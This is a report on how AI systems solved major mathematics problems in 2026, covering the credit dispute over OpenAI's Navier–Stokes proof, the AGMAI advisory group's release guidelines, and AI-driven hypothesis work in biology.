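The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The official wording lists four ways to settle the question, two of which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that a fluid under such a force can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents working in parallel found the proof in 88 hours, and a second model took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean. The argument that followed was about where the approach came from.

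Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on closely related problems, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and also relied on a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, Buckmaster heard on 3 September that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the same method. When he learned that OpenAI's proof was "forced", he called it "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost no one else using that approach.

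Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and that OpenAI didn't answer when he asked whether its model had trained on them. But he says that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and that he isn't accusing anyone.

OpenAI says it heard a rumour on 1 September that two of the Clay problems had been solved and, in response, set its new model to work on all the open ones. Different groups of agents received different versions of each problem, with and without the force. The company denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and it recognises their priority on the forced Euler problem. It said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. In a firmer statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, the company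 says Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system, including through training.

Both of OpenAI's statements can be true, because the firmer one covers only two months. Buckmaster dates the pair's breakthrough to mid-August, within those two months, but they had been using Codex for longer. There was also a quarrel over how to announce the results. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted Alpöge left off a paper. Bubeck denies trying to take credit away from Alpöge, though he apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

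Better records could have settled much of this. The most useful would be a dated inventory of everything used to train the model, which an independent auditor could search for the pair's drafts without making the inventory or the drafts public. A list of hashes would not be enough, because removing someone's name from a file changes its hash. The auditor would also need the agents' timestamped prompts and messages to see whether a person steered them towards the forced versions. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair its prompts, but a neutral reader would have been more convincing. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have published hashes of their drafts as they went along. That would have proved what they had and when, which OpenAI mostly accepts, but not who else had seen it.

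No record could undo the effect of the rumour. Knowing that someone has probably solved a famous problem is valuable when deciding where to send 10,000 agents, and citation rules don't cover hearsay. OpenAI at least disclosed that it had heard the rumour. For other scientists, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the more practical question of whether they can safely use the companies' tools on unpublished work. A promise not to train on their sessions would help, particularly if an outsider could check that the company had kept it.

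Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had the strongest claim to the idea but belonged to neither team. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on their strategy. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story. "We're a little bit in shock," Córdoba told Scientific American. They had published their ideas openly, as scientists are supposed to, and other people used AI to finish the work. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize. Buckmaster and Alpöge later announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof.

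AI has overtaken other researchers without any suspicion about data. Buzzard was partway through formalizing a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic's model finished formalizing an older one in September. He congratulated the company in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena subtitled "Anthropic has beaten me to it". In October, China's Science and Technology Daily reported that at least twice in a recent five-week period, AI had reached an answer that scientists had long been pursuing. A professor with a permanent post can absorb such a loss more easily than a doctoral student whose thesis depended on being first.

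### The mathematicians' advisory group

Mathematicians began to organise before the Navier–Stokes dispute. After an OpenAI model solved a famous geometry problem in May, a group of them issued guidelines to keep AI from overwhelming their field, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. Nearly 8,000 later endorsed another statement, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". OpenAI responded by asking several mathematicians to form an external advisory board.

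They decided instead to set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), according to the group's own account. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, and they take no payment from AI companies. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of results from the company's internal model. On the day the group launched, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems.

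In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026), a member of the group, admits that companies can ignore it or use it for publicity. He joined because he thinks mathematicians who complain about how companies publish should be willing to say how companies ought to do it. Jerome Buzzi, replying to Hairer's post, doubted the value of such advice, since a company that cared about academic standards could easily have hired mathematicians to explain them. But hiring mathematicians would not have given the rest of the profession a say, and more than 600 people responded when the group asked for views.

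AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes between papers that someone understands and papers that nobody understands yet. A mathematician who fully understands a result should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands it yet, the company should search the literature for earlier ideas and cite them, have a model write a readable version of the proof, and publish details of how the model found it. The company should also help pay for the work of understanding the result, through existing non-profit bodies that decide where the money goes.

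This is a sensible departure from the journals' rule that authors must answer for the whole paper. If mathematicians applied that rule strictly, a company would have to withhold a correct proof until someone had learned it, and other people could not start learning it until the company published it.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on this advice for its October release. Leech and colleagues' figures show how far it followed the advice.

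| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on private models | Used an unreleased internal model |
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations |
| Prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Gave both for ten results |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Gave complete formal proofs for 42% |
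| An account of failures on comparable problems | Said it had tried about 4,000 problems |

Without the total of 4,000 problems, readers would have seen only the successes, much as the workshop's reviewers saw only three of The AI Scientist's 37 drafts. OpenAI sorted its results into 372 groups, so the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. Leech and colleagues say OpenAI counts 63% of those as full solutions.

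The advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) rejected it altogether as "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It objected that the company had ignored its first request, to stop testing advanced problems on private models. That is true, but OpenAI could hardly have agreed without abandoning the project. The same document also tells companies to release significant results as soon as possible. Once the proofs existed, withholding them would only have left other people working on problems that OpenAI knew were solved.

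Anthropic's release of the Riemann proof followed only some of the advice. The proof was fully formal, but it came without a readable paper. By contrast, Anthropic says that when an earlier attempt at the hypothesis produced a lesser result, Claude wrote it up as a paper, and two of the company's mathematicians examined the work alongside a Lean proof. AGMAI also asks companies not to use mathematics as marketing. Alpöge announced the proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He admitted that the timing was terrible but denied a commercial motive, according to Huxiu.

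### Why biology still needs the laboratory

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. In May, Nature published papers on Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, two systems that read the literature, propose hypotheses and suggest experiments. According to Nature Asia, Co-Scientist proposed new drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and some looked promising in tests on cell lines. Robin suggested a drug that nobody had proposed for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. It also suggested follow-up studies, which identified possible new drug targets.

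Many drugs that work on cells in a dish later fail in patients. Unlike a formal proof, which establishes that a theorem is true, a good laboratory result mostly justifies a more expensive experiment. Zitnik would have scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. The record would also help establish who or what had the idea.

The enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September shows how hard it is to judge a result's importance early. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of genetic sequences for 21 hours and found an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme was next to repeating stretches of DNA like those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. People did all the biochemical work and do not yet know what the system does, according to Torres.

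Some biologists were annoyed by the comparison with CRISPR. As MIT Technology Review explains, the enzyme was already known, but the pattern around it was new. One biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. Critics also pointed to earlier research. The search may still have saved people a lot of time, but nobody can say whether the find matters until someone discovers its function. The ordinary rules of science work well enough here, because other laboratories can repeat the measurements and reviewers can ask for more evidence before a journal accepts a larger claim.

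Samuel Rodriques, who led the work on Robin, has tried to give biology tests closer to the mathematicians'. In September he published twelve "Millennium Problems for biology", choosing only problems whose answers a standard laboratory could check within days or weeks, as Torres reports. This limit makes the results easier to trust but excludes some of the most important questions, such as whether a drug prolongs patients' lives, which can take years to answer.

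Nature published the editorial "Why AI cannot do good science without humans" alongside Co-Scientist and Robin. Its title describes biology well for now, because people still run the experiments that decide whether an idea is right. It is harder to apply to the Riemann hypothesis, where Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and most of the human work began after the proof was complete.
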